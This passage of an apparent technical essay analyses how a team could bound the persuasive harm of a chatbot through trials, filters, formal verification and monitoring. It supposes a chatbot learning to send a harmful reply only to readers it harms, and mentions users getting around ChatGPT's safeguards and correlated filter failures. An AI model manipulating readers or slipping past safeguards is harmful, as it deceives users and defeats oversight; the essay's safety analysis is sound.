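This is the same condition as before, so the answer is again about 30,000 people. The interval method also requires that the intervals exclude harm. For a claim about one fixed chatbot, counting harms directly is better.

A predictor can still make the chatbot safer before the trial. Suppose the chatbot harms 1 person in 10,000, and a filter built on the predictor prevents 90% of that harm. The chance of a harm-free trial then rises from 5% to 74%. The filter doesn't need valid intervals for this, because the trial measures the harm that remains. A predictor can also flag a risky message before the chatbot sends it, whereas a trial provides only an overall rate.

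It helps less when the bad outcome also occurs without the chatbot, because the team then has to compare two groups. Let b be the rate without the chatbot and d the largest increase the team will accept. If the two groups turn out to have equal rates, ruling out an increase of d with 95% confidence takes about

2b(1 − b) × (1.645/d)²

people in each group. For b = 1% and d = 1 in 10,000, that is 5.4 million. Adjusting for a predictor's forecasts reduces the number by a share r², where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome. A correlation of 0.2 saves 4%. Even then, the comparison limits only the net increase.

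The team may not have to start over if it later changes the chatbot. Conformal Policy Control can reweight the recorded conversations using the probabilities of the messages, which again requires no predictor of human responses.

### Repeated conversations and shared failures

People may talk to a chatbot every day. If each conversation independently carries a risk p, the probability of at least one harm in k conversations is

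1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1/10,000, someone who has one conversation a day has a 3.6% chance of at least one harm in a year, or about 36,000 people per million users. To keep a daily user's yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the rate per conversation must be below about 1 in 3.65 million. Showing that would take about 11 million harm-free conversations.

Conversations with the same person aren't independent, however. At the opposite extreme, the same 1 person in 10,000 might be harmed in every conversation. A year of daily use would then harm 100 people per million, each of them 365 times. The average rate per conversation is the same in both cases, so it only implies that the yearly risk for an average daily user is at most 365p.

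Small effects can also add up. If each conversation raises a reader's belief by two points, none comes near a 40-point threshold, but 25 conversations raise it by 50. The claim about single conversations would still be true even though the reader ends up convinced.

Dependence between one person's conversations also weakens the trial. If 3,000 people have ten conversations each and none comes to harm, the team has 30,000 conversations but possibly only 3,000 independent cases. In the worst case, the data support a limit of 1 in 1,000. The team would learn more by following 30,000 different people through a year of use and counting how many come to harm. This measures yearly risk directly, including any risk that builds up over repeated conversations, though the chatbot may go through several versions in that time.

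Multiplication is most dangerous when a team combines safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and independently, both fail at most once in n² cases. They mention using several models to detect malicious inputs. Suppose two filters each miss 1 harmful message in 100. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss with probability

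0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99.

With ρ = 0, the combined miss rate is 1 in 10,000. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading judges, it is about 1 in 180. The correlation for manipulation filters may differ, but even a correlation of 0.01 would double the rate at ρ = 0.

### Guaranteed safety and models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone is enough. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They propose that each AI system come with a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the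 probability that it doesn't. Outsiders can then challenge each assumption.

For a persuasive chatbot, the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate. A neural predictor would be a trained black-box simulator, which ranks second lowest on their six-level scale of world models. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists a set of possible behaviors for each person without giving their probabilities. The verifier then checks that the system is safe under all of those behaviors.

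This works only if the list is long enough to include what people do and short enough to rule something out. If the model allows any rating from 0 to 100 after any message, it is certainly correct, but the verifier can't approve any message. If the model assumes that one message never raises belief by more than 10 points, the verifier can approve many messages, but the assumption is false for some people. The Bayesian oracle bound involves the same trade-off.

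Several critics have made this kind of objection. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson considers a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. An answer could end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so the developer doesn't know whose mind to model. Dickson also says the approach promises failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm and doesn't rely on a zero failure rate.

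That reply is correct about the proposal, but it doesn't provide a model of people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as when it correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A commenter asked how anyone would produce such a safe overestimate for human psychology. Ammann's post already considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. She also considers it less suitable wherever the result depends on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out. She sees better prospects in electrical grids and supply chains.

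Her post also describes a way to avoid modeling people. If a contained AI may only output a solution that is provably the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, which leaves it almost no freedom to choose words that influence anyone. This could suit some engineering problems, but not a conversation about insomnia, which has no single correct reply.

The programme has since moved further from this problem. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the British funding agency redirected the programme because AI was advancing faster than expected, and the 2026 plan starts with cybersecurity. The critics seem right that nobody can currently prove a useful bound on persuasion from a model of people. The demand for explicit assumptions is still worth keeping, because a regulator can then reject a safety claim over one specific premise.

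### From a valid interval to a decision

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to send a message, and the 90% interval for the reader's rating is 20 to 100. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its responses are more likely. They describe several ways people might use one, which can lead to very different decisions. In the table, 25% of all readers give ratings below 20, 70% from 20 to 80, and 5% above 80.

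| How the reviewer uses the interval | Probability given to a rating above 80 |
|---|---|
| Treats every rating inside it as equally likely | 25% |
| Combines the 90% with how common each rating is | 6% |
| Assumes the worst rating inside it | Acts as if it were certain |

(The second row is 0.9 × 5/75, which wrongly treats the 90% average as the probability for this interval.)

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that assuming the worst is optimal for someone who knows only the coverage and wants to protect against the worst case. This approach suits a safety team. But if every interval includes ratings above 80, a cautious reviewer withholds every message, as they would have done without the intervals, so the predictions don't help with the decision even if their coverage is accurate.

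A calibrated probability is easier to use. If sending a harmful message is 100 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the reviewer should send the message when the probability of harm is below about 1%. This rule can still fail if the reviewer has information that the predictor wasn't given, such as that the reader has just lost a partner. The probability is right on average for people with the same recorded description, but probably not for this reader.

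Wide sets can still be useful in practice. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman described an experiment in which people labelled images with help from an AI model. When the images resembled the model's training data, 95% prediction sets offered little advantage over showing the model's top guesses. For unfamiliar images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. A wide interval might similarly prompt a reviewer to look more carefully, but the coverage guarantee doesn't measure that benefit.

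### Claims a team could defend

Claims about averages are the easiest to support. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a randomized experiment with about 850 people in each group can rule out an average increase of two points, provided the groups' average ratings turn out equal. This would be useful evidence that a message isn't broadly persuasive, though the message could still strongly affect a few people.

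A claim about individual harm can be defensible if it is narrow enough. For example:

*Among British adults who ask this version of the chatbot about sleep this month, fewer than 1 in 1,000 will rate a listed false claim more than 40 points higher the day after the conversation than before it.*

To support this with 95% confidence, the team needs to see no such increases among about 3,000 randomly chosen users, with one conversation each. The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary changes of mind rarely reach it. The claim covers only users who give a first rating.

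The 0.1% limit also holds only if nearly everyone in the trial answers the next day. If 1% don't, and all of them came to harm, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

A fixed set of approved replies makes the claim more secure, because the chatbot can't produce a new kind of manipulation after the trial. The team also has to fix the rule that decides who receives which reply. Suppose one reply harms 1 reader in 1,000 when the chatbot sends it to readers at random. If the chatbot later learns to send that reply only to the people it harms, the claim becomes false even though the approved replies haven't changed.

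The claim should expire at the end of the month unless the team repeats the trial. Until then, the team can keep measuring outcomes in a random share f of conversations and switch to a simpler chatbot if it finds harm. On average, 1/f harms will have occurred by the time the team detects the first one, whatever the harm rate. That is about 100 harms if the team measures 1% of conversations, and about 10 if it measures 10%. For a mild and reversible harm, such as believing in a sleep remedy for a day, that may be an acceptable way to find out that the claim was wrong.
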